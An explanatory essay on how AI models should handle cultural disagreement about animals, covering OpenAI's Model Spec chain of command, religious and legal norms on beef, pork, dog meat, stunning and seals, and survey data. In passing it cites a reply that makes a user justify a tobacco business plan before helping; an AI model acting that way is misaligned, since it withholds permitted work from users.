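# How AI models should handle disagreement between cultures about animals

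## What is the problem, and why study it through animals?

A large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT answers people in most countries. Users in Seoul, Hanoi and Manchester can all ask it whether it is wrong to eat dog. The people around them would answer differently, and in some families the grandparents would disagree with the grandchildren. Whether the model gives these three users the same answer or different ones, the company that trained it has taken a position on how to treat the disagreement, even if nobody there ever discussed the question.

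OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mostly rejects the idea that a capable enough model could work out the right reply by itself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agrees that intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules where success has an objective measure, as in mathematics. But models often work in areas where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make. OpenAI also argues that if it trained models to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers to let people steer models, but this does not settle what a model should do when people steer it in opposite directions or give it no direction.

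### What determines a model's behaviour

A language model is a program that continues text. Its makers train it on a vast body of writing, then on conversations so that it plays one participant in them. Views about cattle, dogs and fish appear throughout that writing, and some will show up in the model's replies whether or not its makers chose them. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour nobody intended, and that no training process covers every situation users bring.

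After training, instructions guide the model's behavior in each conversation. Many people use a model through a product built by another business, called the developer. The developer can write instructions that apply to every conversation, and users typically never see them. The developer of a vegan recipe app might tell the model to suggest only plant-based dishes, while a firm that supplies slaughterhouses might tell the same model to discuss slaughter equipment in plain technical terms. The model also receives the user's messages and whatever the product has stored about that user, such as saved preferences or a memory of earlier chats.

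A default is what the model does when neither the user nor the developer has said what they want. Few people who ask for a recipe first state their religion or their view of animal suffering, so defaults matter a good deal on this subject.

### The levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies around the world have begun to publish documents that describe how they intend their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) call these documents model specifications and observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance for writing them. OpenAI introduced its own, the Model Spec, in May 2024. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company tied it to customizability and to the freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions".

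The Spec is one of several examples, but it is useful here because OpenAI specifies which instruction takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI calls this ordering the chain of command, and it has five levels in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). The examples in the table are OpenAI's, except for the recipe app, which is invented.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it | Example |
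|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing | No help with making biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through messages it adds to a conversation | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The business or person building on the model, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions; developers can also change the defaults | A recipe app's instruction to suggest only plant-based dishes |
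| User | The person in the conversation, plus some defaults in the Spec | Any higher level; users can also change the defaults, but only explicitly | The default of approaching questions objectively |
| Guideline | The Spec | Any higher level, including a mere hint from the user or developer | The default of not swearing, which lapses when a user asks for a realistic pirate |

Root has ranked above every other level only since September 2025. Before that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the top level was called "Platform" and had the same authority as System.

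To apply the scheme, the model gathers every instruction from the Spec and the conversation that might apply to a request. It discards any that conflict with the letter or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. Text that the model merely reads, such as a web page or a quoted email, has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some.

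How a model should handle moral questions about animals depends heavily on the distinction between user-level and guideline-level defaults. Users can change both. Context, such as something in the user's history, is enough to override a guideline, but a user-level default changes only when someone explicitly asks. Tone is a guideline, while truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which OpenAI writes "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A model could therefore reasonably leave pork out of recipes for a user who once mentioned keeping a halal kitchen, without being asked. It is harder to say whether the same hint should change the model's answer to "is it wrong to eat pigs?", since that looks like a matter of objectivity.

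OpenAI also gives an example of a morally awkward request, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply provides the plan, and the bad one insists that the user first justify the venture. By analogy, someone who asks how to roast a leg of lamb should get a recipe without moral commentary. The analogy is imperfect because the lamb has no say in the matter, while the people tobacco harms are mostly its customers, who have at least some.

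OpenAI substantially revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well where their instructions run out. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged and that guidelines were still weak defaults. He also says that OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasizes character and virtue.

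According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added guidance on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what a user wants, and a default on following relevant social norms. The model may take a particular perspective when a user or developer explicitly asks for it, but should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. Applying the default on social norms to dog meat requires first deciding whose norms are relevant.

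It is also unclear how far animals count in the scheme. One of the five values in the new version is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", a phrase that may or may not include a calf. The firm limits look narrower. In 2025, OpenAI described root rules as guarding against catastrophic risks, direct physical harm "to people", breaches of law and attempts to undermine the chain of command. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, likewise reported that the new version keeps firm limits only where people need protection. On that reading, defaults mostly determine how a model treats animals, except where a law applies.

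The Spec is also a target. OpenAI usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and said in October 2026 that its models do not fully meet it. Only testing can show how a model actually answers the question about dogs.

### Three senses of pluralism, and three policies

The word "pluralism" causes confusion in this debate because people use it to mean different things. Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, that they can conflict, and that no single ranking of them is correct. A value pluralist can hold that sparing an animal pain and preserving a religious practice both matter, and that there may be no fact about which matters more.

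Disagreement is different from value pluralism. Surveys can establish that people disagree, but one side may still be right and the other wrong. People disagreed about slavery for centuries, and hardly anyone now concludes that both sides had a point. OpenAI's remark about there being no one correct answer "upon which everyone can agree" sounds like value pluralism on a quick reading, but taken literally it commits the company only to the observation that people don't agree.

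Pluralism can also be a design goal, which is to build a model that represents or adapts to more than one view. This goal doesn't follow from either of the other senses of pluralism or depend on them. Someone who thinks eating meat is simply wrong might still want a pluralistic model because they distrust any company that tries to settle moral questions for everyone. A value pluralist might prefer a model with firm rules because they think somebody has to choose and people are better off knowing what to expect.

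A company that serves many cultures with one model can choose among three broad policies. Under deference to user context, the model adjusts its answers to the values, religion, diet or location that a user states or implies. Under a fixed default, the model gives the same answer to a contested question everywhere, unless someone explicitly changes that. Under regional customization, which OpenAI calls localization, the company changes the model's behaviour by country or region to fit local law or norms.

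A company can mix these policies, and the Model Spec contains a piece of each. Its guidelines adapt to context, while its user-level defaults apply until someone asks for something different. OpenAI has committed that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, localization should never override any principle above guideline level, except to comply with the law. It encourages outside developers to observe the same limit but does not require it. The practical dispute is therefore more about which policy should apply to which questions than about which single policy to adopt.

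### Why animals

Animals have some advantages over abortion or the death penalty as a test of how a model handles moral disagreement. Norms about animals vary enormously, and they differ by species. A household may love one animal, eat another and hold a third sacred, while its neighbours treat the same animals differently.

Moral questions about animals also come up in ordinary requests. Users generally know they are raising a moral question when they ask about the death penalty, but they may not when they ask how to cook a crab. The model's reply will still either include a step for killing the crab quickly or leave it out. Requests about menus, mousetraps, fishing trips and holiday bookings raise similar questions. A model's replies can favor one side many times a day without anyone having asked for its opinion, and tests that consist only of opinion questions will miss most of these cases.

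Many norms about animals are law. Governments regulate which animals people may slaughter and how, and the rules vary from place to place. This gives a company something firmer than custom to adapt to, but it also creates hard cases where local law conflicts with a user's conscience.

Finally, the animals most affected cannot speak for themselves. The chain of command includes OpenAI, developers and users, but not animals, and an animal cannot correct a model's answer or complain to the company. When groups of people disagree, a model that adapts to each group gives each some voice, but a model could adapt perfectly to every human view about animals and still leave out the animals, who have the most at stake. How much that matters depends on what animals are owed, which is part of what people disagree about. Animals' inability to object also limits how far any lesson applies to other disputes,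 because a policy that serves animals badly might work well where everyone concerned can object.

### Four cases

In Case A, a user in Gujarat, an Indian state that bans cow slaughter, asks for a beef curry recipe without mentioning their religion. The model may have the user's location from the product or an earlier chat, but it has no information on whether the user is Hindu, Muslim, Christian or a visitor, or whether "beef" means buffalo, as it often does in India. It could give only the recipe, mention the law, offer an unrequested substitute, or ask a question first.

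In Case B, users writing in Korean, Vietnamese and English ask whether eating dog is wrong. South Korea's parliament voted in 2024 to end the dog meat trade, while dog meat has long been sold openly in Vietnam. The users want a moral judgement, not help with a task. Their language is the only clue to who they are, and it is a weak one because the Korean speaker may live in Los Angeles and the question in English could come from Lagos or Leeds.

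In Case C, a halal butcher in Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, asks for help planning slaughter without stunning (making the animal unconscious first). Flemish law requires stunning, and Muslim authorities differ on whether some forms of it are acceptable. This time the model has plenty of context, since it knows the trade, the religious standard and the place, but the standard as the butcher understands it conflicts with the law.

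In Case D, a user tells a model working as a travel agent to book a holiday that includes an elephant ride. Here the model takes an action, which spends money and leads to an elephant carrying a tourist. The user has expressed no view about elephants, and the developer may have written standing instructions about animal attractions. OpenAI has a principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz notes that the company moved this principle from root to user level in October 2026. OpenAI's stock examples of actions that are hard to reverse are sending an email and deleting a file, which don't settle whether the elephant's treatment counts as a side effect of the booking or is no concern of a travel agent's.

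## How do religious, dietary and legal norms about animals differ?

A Jain and an observant Muslim will both refuse pork, but for largely unrelated reasons. The Jain objects to the harm done to the pig, while the Muslim refuses because God has forbidden its flesh, and would do so even if the pig had never suffered. The Muslim may accept chicken, depending on who slaughtered it and how, but the Jain will refuse that too. Anyone who answers questions from both needs to know the reason behind a rule as well as the rule, because the reason determines what else a person would refuse and which substitutes they would accept.

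### The cow, and the wider rule against harm

Many Hindus do not eat beef, including many who eat other meat. Some cite ahimsa, the principle of non-harm toward living beings. Others speak of devotion, since Hindus associate cows with the god Krishna. Scholars mostly offer an economic explanation, which is that a cow was usually worth more to a farming household alive than dead because it provided milk, dung for fuel and fertilizer, and calves that grew up to pull the plough.

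Historians disagree about how old the Hindu taboo on beef is. Archaeologists have found butchered and cooked cattle bones at several sites of the Harappan civilization, and some early ritual texts recommend beef for mourners after a funeral. D. N. Jha argued in *The Myth of the Holy Cow* that ancient Indians did not treat cattle as inviolable, and the anthropologist Marvin Harris dated general acceptance of the taboo to about 1000 CE. Juli Gittinger rejects the common claim that protecting cows is fundamental to Hinduism, and suggests that upper-caste practice has come to be seen as the purer form of the religion. Followers of Shaktism, a goddess tradition, sacrifice animals and eat meat at certain festivals. The organized campaign to protect cows began much later, when Sikhs of the Namdhari sect opposed cow slaughter in Punjab in the 1860s, and it spread widely among Hindus from the 1880s.

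Hindu scripture also contains arguments for and against killing animals for meat. In the *Mahabharata*, one of the two great epics, a hunter who sells meat defends his trade as righteous. He argues that every creature lives by eating others and that even the farmer's plough kills countless small animals. Other passages contain the opposing view that people should treat beings who feel pain as they would treat themselves. People still make the point about the plough in online arguments about veganism.

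Jains take non-harm much further, and their rule gives the cow no special standing. According to the Jain sutras, all living beings are fond of life and feel pain, so humans must avoid all killing. A Jain should not even cause another person to work in a slaughterhouse. Jain leaders have sometimes tried to extend the rule to non-Jains. They lobbied the Mughal emperors to stop slaughter during an annual Jain festival, and Akbar agreed in the sixteenth century. Jahangir revoked the ban when he took the throne, restored it in 1610 and later revoked it again. Today some Jains also reject milk, which the tradition allows, because of how modern dairies treat cows and calves.

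Buddhists share the principle but have a looser rule about food. The first of their five precepts is to abstain from taking life. In the early texts, however, the Buddha tells monks and nuns to refuse meat only if they have seen, heard or suspected that someone killed the animal for them, and he sets no such limit for lay people. Many Chinese Buddhist monastics eat no meat, while Thai and Tibetan ones often do. Ancient commentators also disagreed about whether the Buddha's last meal was meat. The name of the dish means something like "pig's softness", and they variously took it for pork, bamboo shoots or mushrooms. If a model finds the word "Buddhist" in a user's saved preferences, it can infer very little about whether the user eats meat.

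### Pork, and how an animal must die

Jewish law allows the meat of land animals that both chew the cud and have split hooves. Pigs have split hooves but do not chew the cud. The Quran forbids pork in several places, describes it as impure, and excuses people who eat it out of necessity. Neither the Torah nor the Quran gives the pig's suffering as a reason. Outsiders have proposed explanations ranging from parasites to the difficulty of keeping pigs in dry country, but for a believer God's command is reason enough. Replacing the pork in a recipe with beef slaughtered according to religious law would therefore suit a Jewish or Muslim user, but not a Jain, whose religion forbids harming animals for food.

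Jews disagree about whether the ban on pork still binds them. A conference of American Reform rabbis declared in Pittsburgh in 1885 that the old dietary laws no longer served modern Jews, and many secular Jews eat pork. Observant Muslims agree that bacon is forbidden but disagree about gelatine made from pigskin. Some jurists hold that processing changes it so thoroughly that the ban no longer covers it, while others hold that the ban still applies.

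Both religions also regulate how people kill the animals they may eat. The Jewish method, shehitah, and the Muslim method, dhabihah, both drain the blood through a cut to the throat. According to a Flemish summary quoted by the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), both rites require that the animal be healthy and in good condition when slaughtered, bleed out as fully as possible, and die from the loss of blood.

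Religious believers disagree about whether an animal may be stunned before slaughter. The Jewish applicants in the Belgian case told the court that any stunning makes the meat non-kosher, and they denied that shehitah causes more suffering. The Muslim applicants also insisted that stunning was not a minor detail of the rite. But some Muslim authorities accept a stun from which the animal would recover, and legislators in Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region, pointed out that Belgium already imported halal or kosher meat from countries that stun animals. Two Muslims who ask for halal meat may therefore disagree about whether meat from the same lamb qualifies.

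### India's cattle laws

The Indian constitution gives power over livestock to the states, so India has no national rule on cow slaughter. Article 48 directs the authorities to work toward prohibiting the slaughter of cows, calves and other milk and draught cattle, but courts cannot directly enforce it. The article presents this prohibition as part of modern farming, although much of the political support for it is religious. Most states have passed restrictions, and in October 2005 the Supreme Court upheld such laws in a case from Gujarat, where Case A is set.

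| State | Basic rule | Recent developments |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | No slaughter of cows, calves, bulls or bullocks; buffalo only with a certificate | A 2017 amendment raised the maximum penalty to life imprisonment |
| Madhya Pradesh | No slaughter of cows or their offspring | In December 2026 the chief minister raised the possibility of much harsher penalties |
| Karnataka | No slaughter of cattle; buffalo only from the age of 13 | In December 2026 the cabinet put off a decision on changing the law |
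| Tamil Nadu | Slaughter under conditions set out in a 1958 law | In July 2026 the Supreme Court suspended a High Court order for a total ban |
| Kerala | No statewide ban | None |

Water buffalo do not share the cow's sacred status, and most of the state laws treat them more leniently than cattle or do not cover them. India allows exports of boneless buffalo meat, and a US Department of Agriculture review found in 2016 that these exports had made India the world's largest beef exporter, with about a fifth of the trade. Indians eat very little beef by international standards. If the user in Case A means buffalo, the dish may be legal, and the same recipe works with a longer simmer.

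The law also keeps changing. The Madras High Court had ordered a blanket ban on cow slaughter in Tamil Nadu, but the Supreme Court suspended it after the state government argued that its own law permits slaughter under certain conditions (Outlook India, *Tamil Nadu Cow Slaughter Case Explained*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court stays Madras HC's cow slaughter ban order* (2026) describes the suspension as an interim order, so the case is still open. That same day, Bhatt (2026) reported in *SC rejects plea to enforce anti-cow slaughter laws* that the Supreme Court had declined to hear a petition to make the states enforce their bans. The judges suggested other legal routes, and the petitioner's lawyer withdrew the petition.

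Karnataka's politicians have been just as cautious. The BJP, a Hindu nationalist party, passed the state's strict cattle slaughter law in 2020 and has since lost power there to the Congress party. Some in Congress want to ease the law, and the party has the votes to do so, but it has held back for fear of a backlash from the BJP, according to Coastal Digest's *Fear of BJP backlash keeps Congress cautious on cattle slaughter law* (2026). In early December, the cabinet agreed to repeal another BJP law, on religious conversion, but only asked for legal advice on the cattle law, as Hindustan Times' *Karnataka Cabinet approves repeal of anti-conversion law, seeks advice on cattle law* (2026) reports. Two days later, the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh said that his state could, if necessary, punish cow slaughter as severely as homicide. Webindia123's *We will take stringent legal action* (2026)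 reports this as a statement of intent, and Madhya Pradesh's law has not changed.

Legal protection has not always been good for cows. Farmers must still feed a cow that no longer gives milk, and those who cannot sell it often turn it loose. India had more than five million stray cattle, according to census data the government released in January 2020. Vigilante groups have also attacked people, most of them Muslims, whom they suspected of harming or smuggling cattle. Reuters counted 63 such attacks between 2010 and mid-2017.

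### Dog meat in South Korea

In South Korea, the disagreement over eating dog is mostly between generations. Koreans traditionally ate dog stew on the *boknal*, the three days they consider the hottest of the summer, to build up stamina against the heat. AsiaOne's *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026) covers the last of these days before a national ban. Teo's *South Korea’s dog meat restaurants face their final ‘dog days’* (2026) traces the practice to traditional medicine and poverty, and its decline to more people keeping dogs as companions. Eating dog lasted longest among older and rural people, while younger Koreans began keeping dogs as pets, according to The Straits Times' *Where are they?* (2026). Lee Deok-sung, who has run a dog stew shop in Seoul for 45 years, told Teo that business had fallen to a third of what it used to be. Other owners have tried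 switching to black goat stew, with little success.

In January 2024, South Korea's parliament voted, with no votes against, to ban breeding, slaughtering, distributing or selling dogs for food. The law does not punish people for eating them. The ban takes effect on 7 February 2027, after a three-year transition. From then on, slaughtering a dog for food will carry up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, and breeding or selling one will carry up to two years or 20 million won. These figures come from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026), which drew on Korean newspapers.

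Dog meat farms have closed faster than the government expected. Ko (2026), in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*, reports that 198 of the 1,537 registered farms were still operating on 21 September 2026. They held about 7,600 dogs, down from 468,000 on all farms in August 2024. The ministry of agriculture planned inspections for November and December to find farms that had secretly reopened, and has been searching for unregistered farms every month.

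Of roughly 394,000 dogs registered at farms that had closed, about 97% went to slaughter or into the trade, according to 蕃新聞. Adopters took 623, and public shelters took 498. The government paid farmers more per dog the sooner they closed, and in mid-2025 so many farmers sold at once that the price of a dog fell to between 50,000 and 80,000 won. Officials say they cannot seize or buy the dogs unless the owners give them up, because Korean law treats dogs as private property. For most dogs alive when parliament voted, the ban changed little except when they died, and its benefit is that farmers will stop breeding more.

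A model that treats dog meat as simply "the Korean custom" when answering the Korean speaker in Case B would mostly be describing the customs of the user's grandparents' generation.

### Stunning and the Belgian courts

European Union law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them, with an exception for religious rites. Member states may adopt stricter rules for religious slaughter, but they may not block meat from animals killed under looser rules in another member state. In practice, each country decides how far the exception goes, and Belgium gave responsibility for animal welfare to its three regions in 2014.

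Flanders and Wallonia then ended the exception, in decrees that took effect in January and September 2019. Nobody in either regional parliament voted against them. The Brussels region kept the exception, and its parliament rejected a similar ban in June 2022. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024, the slaughter the exception had allowed was still legal in Brussels but could bring a butcher up to five years in prison a few miles away in Flanders.

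As a compromise, the decrees require stunning in religious slaughter to be reversible, so that it cannot itself kill the animal. For sheep and goats, slaughterers use an electric current that causes unconsciousness. The animal would recover after a short time if its throat were not cut, so it dies only from loss of blood. Reversible stunning was not yet practical for cattle, so Flemish law allows slaughterers to stun them immediately after the cut, until the regional government decides that the reversible method is workable. A model that told the halal butcher in Case C only that "Flanders requires stunning" would omit the difference between the rules for lambs and cows, which the butcher needs to know.

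Jewish and Muslim organizations challenged the Flemish decree, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether EU law permitted it. In *Judgment in Case C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België and Others* (2020), the Court of Justice held that it did, contrary to the opinion of its own advocate general. The judges accepted that the decree limits religious freedom, but found the limit acceptable because it affects one aspect of the rite without prohibiting the rite itself, and because promoting animal welfare is an aim that the EU recognizes. They relied on a scientific consensus that stunning beforehand is the best way to reduce an animal's suffering at slaughter. In assessing whether the measure was proportionate, they also considered that believers could still buy meat from places without the requirement.

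The court also had to explain why the EU lets countries require stunning in religious slaughter but exempts hunting, recreational fishing and cultural or sporting events. It answered that hunters and anglers kill under very different conditions, and that cultural and sporting events produce too little meat to count as food production. This reasonably explains why a slaughterhouse regulation does not cover bullfights, but a believer who has lost a rite for the animals' sake might well ask why the bull's pain should count for less. Spain has fought over bullfighting on other grounds. Catalonia banned it in 2010, but the Spanish Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2016 because it intruded on the national government's powers over cultural heritage.

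The case before the European Court of Human Rights was harder because the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict religious practice only for listed reasons, and animal welfare is not one of them. The applicants argued that the Convention protects people and gives animals no rights. The Court agreed that the Convention does not protect animal welfare as such, but found for the first time that animal welfare can fall under "public morals", which is a listed reason. The judges reasoned that morals change over time, and cited the nearly unanimous votes in the two parliaments and similar laws elsewhere as evidence that they had changed. They found no violation of religious freedom and no discrimination. The judgment was issued on 13 February 2024 and became final that June.

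The judges refused to rule on what Judaism or Islam requires, since "what one person holds as sacred may be absurd or anathema to another". They also stressed that they were not deciding whether the Convention requires stunning. The court objected neither to Flanders banning slaughter without stunning nor to Brussels allowing it, although it conceded that the difference might cast doubt on how much Belgians as a whole care about animal welfare.

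The Belgian government told the European Court of Human Rights that only eight EU countries permitted slaughter without prior stunning, but a few years earlier the European Commission had told the EU court that most did. The human rights court saw no clear consensus among countries, but it did see a gradual movement toward more protection for animals.

Belgian institutions had been divided as well. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, had warned in 2006 and again in 2017 that a ban would restrict religious freedom disproportionately. After the 2024 judgment, the Flemish minister for animal welfare, Ben Weyts, declared that "the door is open" to a ban across Europe. FLAC quotes both Weyts and Yohan Benizri, president of Belgium's federation of Jewish organizations, who objected that the court had let animal welfare "trump the rights of minorities". The barrister Graham Zellick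 also argues that the decision undermines the protection of religious practice, according to New Law Journal's *Strasbourg's silence on ritual slaughter sparks outrage* (2025). He has a point about the court's method, because if legislators' votes are good evidence of public morals, a minority that loses the vote also loses much of its argument in court.

### Seals and the World Trade Organization

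The EU's ban on seal products applies one society's morals to other societies' hunting. In 1983 the EU barred imports of products from the pups of two seal species, after widespread concern about the annual killing. In 2009 it banned the sale of seal products generally, because citizens feared they might be buying the remains of animals that had suffered. The law made an exception for Inuit and other Indigenous hunts that contributed to subsistence. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), governments and organizations representing these peoples had argued that sealing was part of their economy, diet, culture and identity. They also said that traditional hunts did not raise the same moral concerns as commercial ones.

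The ban is meant to reduce the suffering of seals, and a seal does not suffer less because the hunter is Inuit. The exception for Inuit hunters makes sense only if something besides suffering counts, such as a people's claim to its own way of life.

Canada and Norway challenged the EU's ban on seal products at the World Trade Organization. According to the WTO's *EC – Seal Products* (2021), the organization's Appellate Body accepted in May 2014 that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the EU still lost because of the ban's exceptions. Products from Greenland, where most people are Inuit, had access to the European market that Canadian and Norwegian products did not get on the same terms, and the EU could not justify the difference. The American Society of International Law's *Sealing the Deal* explains that the Appellate Body was also troubled that the EU had done nothing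 to improve the treatment of seals in Indigenous hunts, and that the wording of the exception was ambiguous. The Appellate Body objected to how the ban and the exception worked together, but did not require the EU to give up either one.

In 2015 the EU amended the law to make the Indigenous exception explicitly conditional on attention to animal welfare, and removed a separate exception for hunts that manage marine resources. Authorities in Greenland, Nunavut and Canada's Northwest Territories can now certify products for the European market. The trade is very small. Between 2019 and 2022, Denmark recorded about 32 tonnes of imports from Greenland, worth about €1.1 million. Estonia, the only other country to report any imports, recorded 34 kilograms.

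A legal exemption may not help much if the ban has already put customers off. An EUobserver article, whose authors also wrote a 2024 Canadian report, described the ban's effects as "disastrous" for Nunavut, where most people are Inuit, and for communities on Canada's east coast. The writers want to revive the sealing industry, so their assessment is not neutral, but the complaint about Nunavut is notable because the exemption was supposed to protect people there.

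Europeans also disagree among themselves. Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Sweden allow some seal hunting, mainly to protect fisheries, but hunters cannot sell the products unless they qualify for the Indigenous exception. FACE, the European hunters' federation, calls this a paradox in its *Fitness Check on the EU Seal Trade Regulation*. Finnish and Swedish fishing associations have also asked for a review of the rules, according to the European Parliament's *Parliamentary question* (2025). On the other side, a letter from Humane World for Animals to the European Commission, *REFIT EU Regulation on Trade in Seal Products* (2025), cites a public consultation as evidence that citizens still support the ban and have little interest in buying seal products. The Commission began its review in May 2024, and in October 2026 the research project Seals, Stigma and Survival still described the final report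 as delayed.

Many Europeans want the EU to ban fur, but it has not yet done so. More than 1.5 million people signed a petition, which closed in 2023, for an EU ban on fur farming and on the sale of farmed fur. In September 2026 the Commission was still delaying its proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (2026). The signatures are weak evidence of what Europeans in general think, however, because they come from about one EU resident in three hundred and a petition doesn't count people who disagree.

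## What do surveys show about the depth of the disagreement?

Unlike a petition, a survey also counts people who disagree and people who have never thought about the issue, so it can show how far a country's people agree with its laws and with each other. Pollsters have asked Europeans about farm animals for years. Such surveys are rarer elsewhere, and many earlier studies relied on whichever university students were easiest to reach.

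### Where people agree

*International perceptions of animals and the importance of their welfare* (Sinclair et al., 2022) reports a survey of 4,291 adults in fourteen countries, conducted between April and October 2021. Respondents were given a definition of animal welfare that covered health, comfort, food, safety, important behaviour and freedom from pain and fear, then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). About 87% agreed at least somewhat that the welfare of farmed animals in their country was important to them, with national figures ranging from 78% in Nigeria to 97% in Chile. The figure was higher in Pakistan (95%) than in Britain or the United States, so concern for farm animals is not limited to rich countries. About 89% of all respondents thought it important to have laws that protect animals.

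The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, gives similar results from a much larger sample. In March 2023 interviewers spoke to 26,376 people across all 27 member states. According to the European Commission (2023), 84% wanted farmed animals in their country to be better protected than they are now, and over 90% thought farms should meet basic requirements such as enough space, food and water. The wording made it easy to agree. One question, quoted in *Socio-economic analysis of the EU citizens’ attitudes toward farmed animal welfare*, asked how important it is to protect farmed animals "to ensure that they have decent living conditions", and few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose that.

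People can also condemn cruelty without understanding the concept of animal welfare. In *Factors influencing Chinese public attitudes toward farm animal welfare*, a survey of about 3,700 people, 79% agreed that it is cruel for workers to kick dairy cows and beat them with iron pipes, and 77% called it inhumane to raise a lot of chickens in a limited space. Yet 82% did not understand the concept of farm animal welfare, so researchers who used only that term might have concluded that most of these people had no opinion.

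Agreement about protecting animals weakens when doing so could make products worse or more expensive. In *Chinese Public Attitudes towards, and Knowledge of, Animal Welfare*, 82% of respondents wanted farm animals to have enjoyable experiences. But 70% also found animal suffering acceptable if the product was good enough, and 44% if the price was low enough. Europeans and Americans might well give similar answers if pollsters asked them as bluntly.

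Support also falls when the question offers opposition as an option. In *Support For Farmed Animal Laws*, Faunalytics, a research organization that serves animal advocates, summarizes a survey in the United States, Brazil, Russia, India and China. Respondents said how far they would "oppose or support" a law requiring more humane treatment of animals used for food. About 58% supported it, 12% opposed it, and almost a third took neither side. Most people, then, seem to reject hurting animals for no good reason, but they differ over what counts as a good reason, and many of them count taste and price.

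### Which animals matter

Larger differences appear when researchers ask about one species at a time. Sinclair and colleagues had respondents rate the importance of each species' welfare from 1 (extremely unimportant) to 7 (extremely important). These are the averages for six of the fourteen countries:

| Country | Humans | Dogs | Cattle | Pigs | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 6.60 | 6.89 | 6.62 | 6.46 | 6.35 |
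| United Kingdom | 6.64 | 6.39 | 6.05 | 6.01 | 5.74 |
| India | 6.32 | 6.17 | 6.14 | 5.70 | 5.75 |
| China | 6.74 | 6.13 | 5.82 | 5.67 | 5.24 |
| Sudan | 6.19 | 5.11 | 5.50 | 4.19 | 5.47 |
| Pakistan | 6.54 | 4.15 | 6.27 | 2.33 | 6.12 |

Pakistanis rated cattle and fish higher than the British did, and pigs far lower. A score of 4 meant either "no opinion" or "don't know the species", which probably explains some lukewarm ratings of koalas in countries that have none, but cannot explain the Pakistani score of 2.33 for pigs.

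Sinclair and colleagues accept that the low ratings are partly due to Muslims regarding pigs, and often dogs, as unclean, but they warn against relying on religion alone. They point out that respondents in Malaysia, a mostly Muslim country, did not rate dogs low, though only about a third of their Malaysian respondents were Muslim. Bangladesh is a better example, because 91% of respondents there were Muslim and the average ratings were still 5.72 for dogs and 5.05 for pigs, both well above Pakistan's.

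Respondents in Australia, Brazil and Chile rated the welfare of dogs above that of humans. These ratings do not show which they would save if they had to choose. Someone might give dogs a 7 and people a 6 because people can look after themselves, and still rescue a person from a fire before a dog. The Moral Machine, an online game that MIT researchers launched in 2016, made players choose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit. In some scenarios, the choice was between people and cats or dogs. Most players spared the people, but this preference was much weaker in a group of mainly Latin American countries, which fits the ratings from Brazil and Chile. The players chose to take part, and many were young men, so they do not represent their countries.

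Faunalytics' *Global Attitudes Towards Animal Welfare* describes a study of 20,802 people in 23 countries, which mostly found that people don't feel closer to animals they don't eat. People in goat-eating countries felt as connected to goats as people elsewhere did, and the same was true of pigs. Hindus did report more connection to cows than other people, while Muslims reported less connection to pigs. A user who avoids eating an animal may revere it or find it repulsive, and an AI model can't tell which from diet alone.

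### Differences within and between countries

National averages can make two countries look further apart than their people are. Suppose that 100 people in each of two invented countries say how far they agree that it is wrong to kill an animal for food when other food is available:

| Answer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 |
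| 4 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 3.35 | 2.65 |

Half the people in Country A agree, against a quarter in Country B, so it is fair to say that the two countries lean in opposite directions. Yet 75 of the 100 people in Country A can each be paired with a different person in Country B who gave the same answer. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from Country B will object to the killing more strongly about 25% of the time, and the two will give the same answer about 19% of the time. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is about 1.53 within each country and only 0.12 between the two averages, so country accounts for about 7% of the total variation.

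The share can be even smaller in real data. Sinclair and colleagues reported a test statistic of F = 14.88 (with 13 and 4,278 degrees of freedom) for differences between countries in how important people found the welfare of farmed animals. Country therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation (13 × 14.88 divided by (13 × 14.88 + 4,278)). The other 96% is between people in the same country. Some of that is noise, since people misread questions and might answer differently next week. The wording is also vague, so people who mean quite different things by "important" can all tick the same box.

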